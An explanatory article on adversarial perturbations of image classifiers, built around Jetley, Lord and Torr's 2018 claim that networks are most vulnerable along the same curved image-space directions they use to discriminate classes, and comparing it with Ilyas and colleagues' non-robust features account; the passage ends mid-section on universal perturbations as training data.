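# Adversarial directions as discriminative directions: the 2018 argument of Jetley, Lord and Torr

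## Why accurate image classifiers can be fooled by small changes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "deer", from a fixed list. In the 2010s the most accurate classifiers were deep convolutional networks, which pass a picture through many layers of small filters. Training on labelled examples determines the filters' settings. Someone who knows these settings can usually change the label a network gives a picture by altering the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. A small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a different label, is called an adversarial perturbation.

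In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), the Oxford researchers Jetley, Lord and Torr argued that image classifiers are most easily fooled by the same patterns of pixel change that they use to tell classes apart. They proposed this as a reason why high accuracy and vulnerability to small changes occur in the same networks. The claim follows from simple geometry for linear classifiers, the simplest kind, but for deep networks it is empirical and open to dispute.

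### Images, scores and directions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in total. Stacked in a column, these numbers form a vector, which is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space (Johnson 2022, lecture slides). A classifier with ten classes turns this vector into ten scores, called logits, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. In a linear classifier, each class has its own 3,072 weights. The score for a class is the sum of each brightness value multiplied by its weight, written w·x, usually with a constant added.

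The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. It is flat for a linear classifier but can bend for a deep network. Curvature measures how strongly the boundary bends along a given direction.

A perturbation r is also a list of 3,072 numbers, one to add to each pixel value. Its length, the l2 norm ||r||, is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers. Some authors instead measure size by the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. An image-space direction is a fixed pattern of pixel changes, scaled to length 1, that one can add to any image in any amount. Jetley and colleagues add s times the direction to the original image and track how a class score changes as s varies.

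A direction is adversarial if moving an image slightly along it changes the label the network assigns. A direction is discriminative if the image's component along it helps to separate the classes.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier tells frogs from deer using a single score, w·x, which we can think of as the frog score minus the deer score. A positive score means frog and a negative score means deer. The vector x holds the image's 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and each weight in w is either +1 or -1. One image scores 25, so the classifier labels it a frog.

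Lowering every pixel value whose weight is +1 by 0.01, and raising every pixel value whose weight is -1 by the same amount, takes 0.01 off the score for each of the 3,072 values, or 30.72 in total. The score drops to -5.72 and the label changes to deer. Each pixel value moves by only about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The length of the whole perturbation is 0.01 times the square root of 3,072, or 0.55, which is about 2 percent of the length of a uniformly mid-grey image (27.7).

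Random noise of the same length typically moves the score by only about 0.55, because some of its entries raise the score, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. Noise would need a length of roughly 25 to shift the score by 25, which would make it nearly as large as the picture.

A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, which equals ||w|| times ||r|| times the cosine of the angle between w and r. For a fixed length of r, the change is greatest when r points along w or directly against it. The shortest route to the boundary therefore runs along w, and its length is |w·x|/||w||. In the example, that is 25 divided by 55.4, or 0.45. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the perturbation in closed form as w multiplied by -w·x/||w||². With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to each pair, with the difference between the two classes' weight lists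 in place of w.

In a linear classifier with weight vector w, a step of any length at right angles to w does not change the score. The classifier's decisions therefore depend only on the image's component along w, which is also the direction in which the classifier is most vulnerable. Removing its vulnerability along w would therefore mean changing its decisions.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier in d dimensions, a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as the shortest effective one to change the label (√d is 55 here). An attacker restricted to a random subspace with only 1 percent of the dimensions can still change the label with a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest one overall. They extended both results to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries have low enough curvature.

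### The puzzle in deep networks

A deep network's score is not w·x for any fixed w, so none of this automatically applies to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported that deep networks have the weakness, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see.

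In their tests on handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified only 1.54 percent of the digits not used in training. Perturbations that changed pixel values by about 0.065 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors on those digits. Noise of size 1 made the digits almost unreadable to a person, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

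The perturbations also fooled networks they were not built for, so they were not a quirk of one training run. Those built for the 200-unit network caused 20.3 percent error in a network of a different size, and Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

In 2018, it was still a puzzle why accurate networks could be fooled so easily. A network's success on unseen images suggests that it has found real differences between the classes, yet a tiny change to almost any image can make it give a wrong label. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called this the adversarial examples paradox, because the classes seem to be "both well-separated and intersecting everywhere". According to Jetley and colleagues, the common view was that networks had learned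 their classes properly and happened to have a weak spot, which researchers should defend.

Not everyone found this paradoxical. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) pointed out that ordinary training minimises average error on images drawn from the data. That objective doesn't account for an adversary, so there is no reason to expect the trained classifier to withstand one. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain which directions are vulnerable or why those directions are.

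### Two explanations before 2018

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the problem to excessive linearity. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. As a result, many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in score, as in the example with 3,072 weights. The paper's evidence is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that should work only if networks behave roughly linearly. The method computes the gradient of the training loss, which is how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, and then moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. With a step of 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A deep network classifying all ten digits had an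 error rate of 89.4 percent with the same step.

Goodfellow and colleagues also increased the size of the step along the attack direction and found that the wrong labels filled long, unbroken stretches. This was evidence against an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial images sit in scattered, improbable pockets. The direction of the step mattered far more than the exact point where it landed.

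Tanay and Griffin were not convinced by the argument from adding up small changes. In that argument, the image's own score stays fixed while the number of pixels grows, but the score w·x is also a sum over pixels and grows at the same rate. They checked this by enlarging the digit images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by more than 50. The perturbations that fooled a linear classifier looked just as strong as before. They also built a toy problem in which half of each image was noise and the other half was all black or all white, depending on the class. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noisy half, and the only way to flip its label was to turn the black half white. A person would have changed their answer too, so linearity alone had not produced adversarial examples.

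Tanay and Griffin attributed these errors to a tilted boundary. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary can separate the classes well within the sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet everywhere, so a short step off the sheet crosses it. They attributed the strongest cases to overfitting, where training fits accidents of the sample along directions in which the images barely vary. Tilting the boundary along such a direction has almost no effect on accuracy. In one of their calculations, the variance of the images was a million times smaller along the tilt direction than across it, and tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changed the label of only 0.2 percent of the images.

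*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart and found that it crosses many of the network's linear pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. The linear account's assumption of a single linear region around each image is therefore not literally true. But crossing many pieces need not change the slope by much. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in convolutional networks with random weights, a single step along the gradient flips the label with high probability, and that the step need only be a constant multiple of 1/√d of the image's length. The proof works by showing that the gradient hardly changes over that distance. (It assumes smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and layers that do not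 widen too fast.) Approximate linearity is therefore enough to produce the weakness, at least in untrained networks.

### Two further attacks

DeepFool is an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19 percent of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7 percent for the fast gradient sign method.

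Both of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single perturbation that changes the label of a large share of all images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) constructs one by going through a set of images one at a time, adding the small change needed to fool each image that the current perturbation does not, and trimming the total back to a fixed length. At about 4 percent of the typical image length, the finished perturbations changed the label of 82 to 90 percent of unseen images on six ImageNet networks. Random perturbations of the same length changed the label of 10 percent on the one network where they were tested.

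They then collected the shortest adversarial perturbations of many different images and looked for shared directions. A random combination of the 100 most shared directions fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of new images. This suggests that the decision boundaries near very different images have similar orientations, so a deep network has something like the single w of a linear classifier, spread over a modest number of directions. The universal patterns also pushed most images into a few dominant labels, although the algorithm's objective did not require this.

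### The claim of 2018

Jetley, Lord and Torr used the curvature of the decision boundary to find directions, which are patterns that can be added to an image. They argued that particular directions belong to particular classes. For example, adding more of one pattern raises a network's score for "frog" on almost any image, and adding more of another lowers it. On their account, the network classifies ordinary images by responding to how much of these patterns each image contains, and an attacker fools it by adding the patterns. Accuracy and vulnerability therefore have the same source, and a defence that weakens the network's response to the patterns also reduces its accuracy. They objected to calling this overfitting, because the vulnerable directions helped the networks about as much on unseen images as on training images.

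The argument combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the network relies on a direction, meaning that its scores change when the image's component along that direction changes. The second is that this component differs between the classes, in new images as well as old ones. Both claims hold for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin observed, its weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7, so the direction of attack is also a fair summary of how the two digits differ. Their tilted classifier relies heavily on a direction that carries almost no information about the class. The random networks of Daniely and Mehalel are a more extreme case, because they have not been trained on any data and a single step still fools them. Conversely, a pattern can separate the classes well but have no weight in the network, and changing the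 image along it then has no effect on the scores.

A successful attack along some direction is therefore evidence only about the network. Showing that the direction also carries class information requires a different experiment, such as reducing unseen images to their components along the vulnerable directions and counting how many the network still labels correctly.

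## How the paper finds the directions and tests them

DeepFool finds a different perturbation for every image, but Jetley and colleagues needed directions that belong to the whole network. They adapted a method for finding directions along which the decision boundary bends in the same way near many images (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*).

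### Algorithm 1

The algorithm runs once for each class. Take the class "frog" in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

1. Pick an image that the network labels as something else, say a deer, and run DeepFool with "frog" as the target. DeepFool stops almost exactly on the decision boundary, where the frog score and the deer score tie.
2. At that point, compute the Hessian of the frog score minus the deer score. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives, here 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, and it describes how the slope of the score difference changes from place to place.
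3. Do the same for every other image that the network does not label "frog", and average the Hessians.
4. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average.

For a direction v of length 1 and a Hessian H, vᵀHv is the second derivative along v of the frog score minus the other class's score. It is positive if this difference curves upward, like a U, and negative if it curves downward. The eigenvectors are 3,072 directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the average second derivative along its eigenvector. Jetley and colleagues sort the directions by eigenvalue into positively curved, negatively curved, and flat, where flat means that the eigenvalue is near zero.

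The eigenvalues are not quite curvatures. For a vector v of length 1 that runs along the boundary, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) gives the boundary's curvature along v as vᵀHv divided by the steepness of the score difference at that point. Algorithm 1 leaves out the division, so images where the scores are steep count for more in the average. The boundary points are also approximate, because DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

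Averaging makes sense only if the boundary curves in the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues had checked this on LeNet and Network-in-Network (NiN), two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Near ordinary images, the boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions. For LeNet, they identified the directions in which the boundary curved most near 100 training images, and found that it also curved strongly in those directions near 1,000 unseen images. The top directions looked like small patches of stripes.

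### Measuring curvature on a network made of flat pieces

Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the networks' scores are piecewise linear. As Jetley and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, the exact Hessian is therefore zero inside each linear piece and undefined where pieces meet. They computed the curvature numerically instead, which in effect measures a smoothed version of the boundary.

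The function |s|, two straight lines meeting at zero, shows how this works. A numerical second derivative adds the values one step h to either side, subtracts twice the value in the middle, and divides by h². At s = 0 this gives 2/h, so the kink counts as an upward bend even though both lines are straight. But the result depends on the step size. It is 4 when h is 0.5 and 1 when h is 2. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) defends the general approach by arguing that a ReLU network is close to a smooth function at any scale somewhat coarser than its linear pieces.

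Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoided the problem by training networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs, which made little difference to accuracy. They also derived a formula for the curvature of the boundary itself and consider several earlier estimates inaccurate, including those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, the boundary was notably more curved along adversarial directions than along random ones. The link between curvature and vulnerability therefore does not come from the numerical shortcut, though the individual values from 2017 and 2018 may be inaccurate.

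### Why a shared curved direction fools many images

An image, the shortest route from it to the boundary, and a direction v at right angles to that route all lie in a flat slice through image space. If the boundary is a straight line in this slice, a path from the image along v runs parallel to it and never crosses. But the boundary may bend around the image so tightly that it stays inside a circle of radius R that touches it at the point nearest the image. The path along v then crosses the boundary by the time it leaves the circle.

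If the nearest boundary point is at distance r, the step leaves the circle after a distance of √(2Rr − r²). With r = 1, that is about 10 for a circle of radius 50 and exactly 3 for a circle of radius 5, so a boundary that bends more sharply requires a shorter perturbation. If the boundary bends like this along the same v near most images, one fixed step along v is a universal adversarial perturbation, meaning that it changes the label of most images.

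Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose that near almost every image the boundary has curvature at least κ = 1/R along most directions in some m-dimensional subspace, and that the nearest boundary point is at distance 1. Then there is a universal perturbation of length roughly κ⁻¹/√m + κ^(−1/2). The first term allows for patterns that point partly away from the boundary of a given image.

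The theorem also suggests making universal perturbations by drawing random patterns from the subspace. These patterns changed LeNet's label for nearly 85 percent of unseen images, at a fifth of the length of the random noise required to fool most images. Finding the subspace took 100 training images, while the original algorithm for universal perturbations required at least 2,000 to do as well.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* points out that a curved boundary is not easier to attack in every kind of classifier. For neural networks, the connection between curvature and vulnerability is an observed correlation. It concerns only where the network is vulnerable, and does not yet show whether the curved directions help to tell frogs from deer.

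Jetley and colleagues drew further predictions from the same account. A step along a positively curved direction for "frog" should move images into that class, because Algorithm 1 computed the direction with "frog" as the target. A step along a negatively curved direction should move frog images out of the class, and a step along a flat direction should have no effect.

### Class scores along a direction

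Jetley and colleagues tested these predictions by plotting one class score against the step size s, from large negative to large positive values. One positively curved "frog" direction of NiN looks like a pattern of diamond-shaped stripes. Adding or subtracting this pattern raises the frog score, and the network labels a deer with mild striping "frog". Moving either way along a negatively curved direction lowers the frog score, and the network classifies frogs as other classes.

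Many of the curves were roughly symmetric about a middle value of s and rose or fell steadily on each side of it. Jetley and colleagues attribute the symmetry to contrast. A classifier of natural images usually has to ignore whether a pattern is lighter or darker than its surroundings, because a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. MNIST's handwritten digits always have the same contrast, and networks trained on them do not always show the symmetry.

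The curves also kept nearly the same shape from one image to the next and mostly shifted up or down. An image's score is therefore approximately G(a) + H(b), where a is the image's component along the direction and b is the rest of the image. This holds exactly for a linear classifier, where G is a straight line. In the deep networks G is curved, but the effect of adding the pattern still depends little on what the image shows. Several directions can behave this way at once, so an attacker can use them almost independently.

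The same trends appeared across whole datasets for LeNet on MNIST, NiN and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG on CIFAR-100. For each network, Jetley and colleagues picked a target class at random and moved all images along that class's most positively curved direction. As the images moved farther either way, the target class's median score eventually exceeded the highest score among the other classes. Moving images along flat directions had no effect on the scores over a wide range of step sizes.

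This offers an explanation for the dominant labels of universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each ImageNet class to the label that its perturbed images most often received, the arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to the same label. They guessed that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. According to Jetley and colleagues, a universal perturbation consists of patterns that raise the scores of particular classes, so it pushes almost any image towards those classes. This explanation is more specific than the original guess, and the class-score curves support it. But it does not explain why certain labels dominate, since Algorithm 1 finds curved directions for every class.

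### Accuracy on part of the image

The curves show that a network responds to the curved directions when someone adds them to an image. To test whether it also uses them to classify ordinary images, Jetley and colleagues removed everything else from the images. They took d directions for each class, combined them into one subspace, and projected every image onto it. With ten classes and d = 30, for example, an image keeps its components along at most 300 directions and loses the other 2,772 or so. The unchanged network then classified the projected images.

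When they kept the most curved directions, accuracy rose quickly with d, and in many cases a fairly small number of directions was enough to determine most labels. It made little difference whether these directions were positively or negatively curved. When they kept only the flattest directions, accuracy was far lower. Along the most curved directions, results were almost identical for training and unseen images, and a gap appeared only as less curved directions were added.

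This is the paper's main evidence that the curved directions are discriminative in the data as well as for the network, because the labels were also correct on images outside the training set. The result for the flat directions shows only that these networks make little use of them. The images may still contain class information in those directions that another classifier could use.

### Attacks in the same subspaces

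Fawzi and colleagues had already measured how much attacks use these directions, by projecting perturbations onto 200 shared curved directions and calculating how much of their length remained. DeepFool-style perturbations kept 64 percent of their length on LeNet and 60 percent on NiN, compared with 25 percent for random noise. The difference between two randomly chosen images kept only about 10 percent.

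Jetley and colleagues repeated the measurement for DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method, universal perturbations and saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel value affects a class score. The subspaces that gave high accuracy also contained a large share of each attack's length. This is partly expected, because gradient-based attacks follow the directions in which the scores change fastest. The more informative result is that the same directions help the network label unseen images correctly.

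The 10 percent figure may explain why small perturbations are enough. Because the squared lengths of perpendicular components add, the 200 curved directions account for only about 1 percent of the squared difference between two typical images. A network that tells classes apart by such small components has to respond strongly to them, so an attacker needs to add only a little. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, except that these directions also help the network classify new images.

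Jetley and colleagues also found the directions in a simpler way. If a class score follows a symmetric curve such as ½ks², its slope at s is ks, so strong curvature goes with a steep slope except near the middle. First derivatives should therefore reveal the same directions as second derivatives. They stacked the DeepFool perturbations of many images into a matrix and applied a singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular directions ranked by how much the perturbations have in common along each. Projecting images onto the top-ranked and bottom-ranked directions reproduced the earlier accuracy results. The method is practical for ImageNet, although memory limits forced them to shrink the perturbations to 100 by 100 or 120 by 120 pixels first.

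They then ran DeepFool, projecting its gradients onto a chosen subspace at each step so that it searched only there for the shortest perturbation. DeepFool found short perturbations only when the subspace contained directions that the network used for classification, and needed much longer ones otherwise.

In the same experiment, perturbations were shortest where a person could recognise the projected images, and long where a person could not. Jetley and colleagues concluded that "the issue is in the net's response to the features", not in the feature space itself. A person can see the same components in an image without being fooled by a slight change in them. On this view, the directions are useful, but the network responds to them too simply and too steeply.

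The conclusion is reasonable, but the trend behind it is partly automatic. Adding directions to a subspace can only shorten the best available perturbation and restore more of the image, so for any network, perturbations would get shorter as the images became more complete.

### The downsampling test

If a network needs these directions to classify images, a defence that removes some of them should lower its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet images. They shrank each 227-by-227-pixel image and enlarged it again before passing it to the network, which removes fine detail. They did the same to images carrying DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network, then multiplied what remained of each perturbation by up to 10.

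| Reduced size (pixels per side) | Accuracy | Fooled, original strength | Fooled, 2 times | Fooled, 5 times | Fooled, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

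At 100 pixels, the defence lowers accuracy by nearly 10 points and reduces the share of images on which the old perturbations fool the network from 100 percent to 41.65 percent. When the perturbations are scaled up tenfold, that share rises to 88.30 percent, though they are still only about 1.5 percent as long as the images. Noise tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that random noise of that length would fool the network far less often.

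The 41.65 percent probably overstates the effect of the unscaled perturbations. An image counts as fooled if its label differs from the one the network gave the original, and resizing alone changes some labels. This would explain why the unscaled perturbations appear to fool more images at 100 pixels than at 200, even though resizing to 100 pixels weakens them more.

An attacker who knows about the resizing can compute new perturbations that still work after it. Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to directions that are preserved when the image is shrunk, and it was as effective against the defended network as it had been against the original.

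Jetley, Lord and Torr inferred that suppressing the vulnerable directions must lower accuracy, whether a defence compresses the image or dampens responses inside the network. The network also stays vulnerable along whichever directions it still uses. This contradicts the hope of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that suppressing the shared curved subspace was the key to robust classifiers.

The inference is well supported for a network whose weights stay fixed, but the amount of accuracy lost to the defence can vary. At 200 pixels, the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points, and the original perturbations fooled the network on only a third of the images. The experiments do not show whether retraining could let a network avoid this loss, a question later work took up.

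### The reviewers' complaints

The paper's three NeurIPS reviewers found its main observation interesting, and one called the projection experiments smartly designed. All three found the draft hard to follow, and their complaints included convoluted writing, sloppy notation, missing definitions and plots without labelled axes. One recommended a complete rewrite with more equations and less space for earlier work. The published version does define the class-score curves formally.

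One reviewer asked how the argument fits with defences that reportedly gain robustness while losing almost no accuracy. Another objected that the draft did not address, even intuitively, why accuracy and vulnerability are linked or whether the problem can be solved. The published paper attributes the link to the networks' simple responses to a limited set of patterns, but it does not explain why training produces them.

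## How the claim relates to non-robust features

A year later, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT proposed a reason why training produces networks that respond to such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), they argued that ordinary image collections contain many faint patterns that predict the label. People do not notice these patterns, but nothing in training for accuracy alone stops a network from using them, and an attacker can fool the network by altering them. Ilyas and colleagues counted the 2018 results as further evidence for this view. The two accounts overlap, but less closely than this suggests.

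### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or something for which people have no word. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = -1, the definitions are:

- A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least some positive number ρ.
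- A feature is **robustly useful** if the correlation survives an attack. For each image, an adversary picks the allowed perturbation δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible, and the average of these worst values must still be at least some positive number γ.
- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if the average is clearly positive on clean images and negative under attack.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls the worst-case average a feature's robust usefulness. This value depends on how large a perturbation the adversary may use, so the same feature can be robust against perturbations of length 0.1 but not of length 0.5.

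These definitions don't depend on whether a trained network uses the feature. Ilyas and colleagues use a simple model of training to explain which features a network uses. Their model classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness on clean images, so the classifier uses both robust and non-robust features.

### Training on wrong labels

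Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. They take a CIFAR-10 photograph of, say, a dog and choose a target class, such as "cat". They find a perturbation of length at most 0.5 (with pixel values between 0 and 1) that makes an ordinarily trained network label the photograph "cat", and they give the perturbed photograph that label. They do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the results, and test that network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

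Most of the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Because the targets were drawn at random, the perturbation is the only systematic link between an image and its assigned label. The new network nevertheless labelled 63.3 percent of the clean test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 percent for random targets and 96.6 percent for normal training.

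A small perturbation can also shift robust features slightly towards the target, and the new network might learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this explains at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points on the random-target dataset. To guard against it, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which they moved each class towards its own fixed target, so that all dogs received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dog would then mislabel dogs in the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the nine ImageNet classes.

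The size of the effect varies a lot. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network and got 46.8 percent accuracy with random targets and 21.9 percent with fixed ones. Both results are above chance, but the fixed-target result is only half the original figure.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the effect is not specific to adversarial perturbations. A network trained on unmodified images, all labeled with a model's incorrect predictions, also did well on the original test set. A model's mistakes evidently carry information about how it distinguishes classes. In the random-target experiment, however, Ilyas and colleagues chose the labels at random before computing the perturbations, so whatever the new network learned had to come from the perturbations.

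They also tried the reverse, a "robustified" dataset that keeps mainly robust features. To build it, they used an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on inputs perturbed at each step to raise the loss. For each training image, they took another random image and altered it until this network's last internal layer gave nearly the same output for it as for the original. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4 percent accuracy on clean test images. Robust accuracy, the share still correct under the worst perturbation the attack could find, was 48.2 percent for perturbations of length 0.25 and 21.85 percent for length 0.5. At the same lengths, a network trained normally on the original images scored 4.49 percent and zero, and the adversarially trained network scored 82.48 and 70.90 percent.

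Changing only the data therefore made ordinary training produce a somewhat robust network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. They found 19.5 percent robust accuracy for perturbations of length 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 8.2 percent when they trained without the usual random flips and crops. The data seem to account for some of the vulnerability, but far from all of it.

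### Are the 2018 patterns non-robust features?

In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues write that the patterns found by Jetley and colleagues are "meaningless to humans" and can cause misclassification, but are also essential for ordinary classification. They suggest treating these patterns as non-robust features.

Let d be a unit vector, and suppose that an image's component along it, d·x, averages +m in one class and -m in the other. Let s be the standard deviation of this component over all images, with the two classes equally common. The corresponding feature is f(x) = d·x/s, and its usefulness is m/s. A perturbation of length e does the most damage when it lies along d and shifts the component by e towards the wrong class. The worst-case usefulness is (m - e)/s.

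Two directions can be equally useful on clean images but perform very differently under attack. Here e is 0.5, and the last two columns give the share of images that each feature alone would classify correctly, assuming its values are normally distributed within each class.

| Half-gap m | Spread s | Usefulness | Worst-case usefulness | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
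| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | -0.2 | 62% | 42% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 62% | 60% |

A discriminative direction gives a non-robust feature exactly when half the gap between the classes along it is smaller than the perturbation. The spread within each class does not affect this. A direction can therefore help to separate the classes without giving a non-robust feature, and high accuracy on images projected onto a set of directions does not show whether those directions give non-robust features.

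The translation is better supported once it takes the network's response into account. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which each class is a cloud of normally distributed points. If the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its half-gap divided by its variance within a class. In the example, the first direction gets ten times the weight of the second, although both are equally useful. An attacker seeking the shortest perturbation moves along each direction in proportion to its weight, and so mostly along the first. Among equally useful directions, the network in this model is therefore most vulnerable along those with the smallest class gaps. Ilyas and colleagues also prove that adversarial training acts as if every direction had more variance than it does, which most reduces the weight of the directions with the least variance.

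Real networks may behave similarly, since typical images differ so little along the curved directions. But translating the claim into terms of non-robust features requires knowing how far apart the classes lie along individual directions, which Jetley and colleagues did not report.

Many of the 2018 score curves are roughly symmetric, which causes a further difficulty. A function such as d·x cannot represent a symmetric curve, because it rises in one direction along d and falls in the other. The matching feature has to be something like |d·x|, which measures the strength of the pattern regardless of sign.

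Suppose that frogs have a component of +4 or -4 along d, equally often, and other animals have +1 or -1, also equally often. The average of d·x is zero in both groups, so d·x has zero usefulness as a feature. The average of |d·x| is 4 for frogs and 1 for the others, so |d·x|, after shifting and scaling, has a usefulness of 1. With e = 0.5, its worst-case usefulness is 0.67. Comparing the class averages along d would not show that the direction is highly discriminative. A direction and a feature are different kinds of thing, because many functions can be computed from the component along one direction, some useless, some robust and some non-robust.

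### Fixed networks and retrained networks

The two groups also ran different tests. Jetley and colleagues' projection tests showed that the curved directions help a fixed network label unseen images. They did not show that the information in those directions is fragile, because a subspace of several hundred directions can include coarse shapes that a person recognises, and a small perturbation cannot turn the shape of a frog into the shape of a deer.

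Relabelling isolates what small perturbations can change, and a new network has to learn from those changes without sharing the first network's weights. This is stronger evidence that the information is in the data. But each image gets its own perturbation, so the experiment does not show where in image space the useful part lies, or whether a few hundred shared directions contain it. It also does not measure how much of a normal network's 95 percent accuracy depends on non-robust features, since a network can learn from a cue when nothing else is available but rely on it little otherwise.

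The 2018 experiments analysed one network at a time, so they could not show the link between networks that Ilyas and colleagues found. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The designs that learned most from this dataset were also the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's perturbations after normal training. This is consistent with the idea that different networks learn the same non-robust features from the data. That idea doesn't explain every adversarial perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built some from which a new network learns nothing useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such "adversarial bugs" as a separate category.

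The accounts also differ on the cause: Jetley and colleagues blamed the network's response to the features, while Ilyas and colleagues emphasised the features in the data. Both matter in the worked example, because the data determine the gaps and spreads, and training for accuracy turns them into steep or shallow responses. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a toy dataset on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. On some datasets, therefore, robustness does not require losing accuracy, even if it does for a network whose weights stay fixed.

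### Universal perturbations as training data

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to directly testing whether the 2018 claim can be restated in terms of non-robust features. Park, Wei and colleagues reran the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations, adding one pattern per target class to a whole batch of images and keeping the images on which it worked. The experiment is relevant to the 2018 claim because Jetley and colleagues describe a positively curved direction as a universal perturbation for a particular class.

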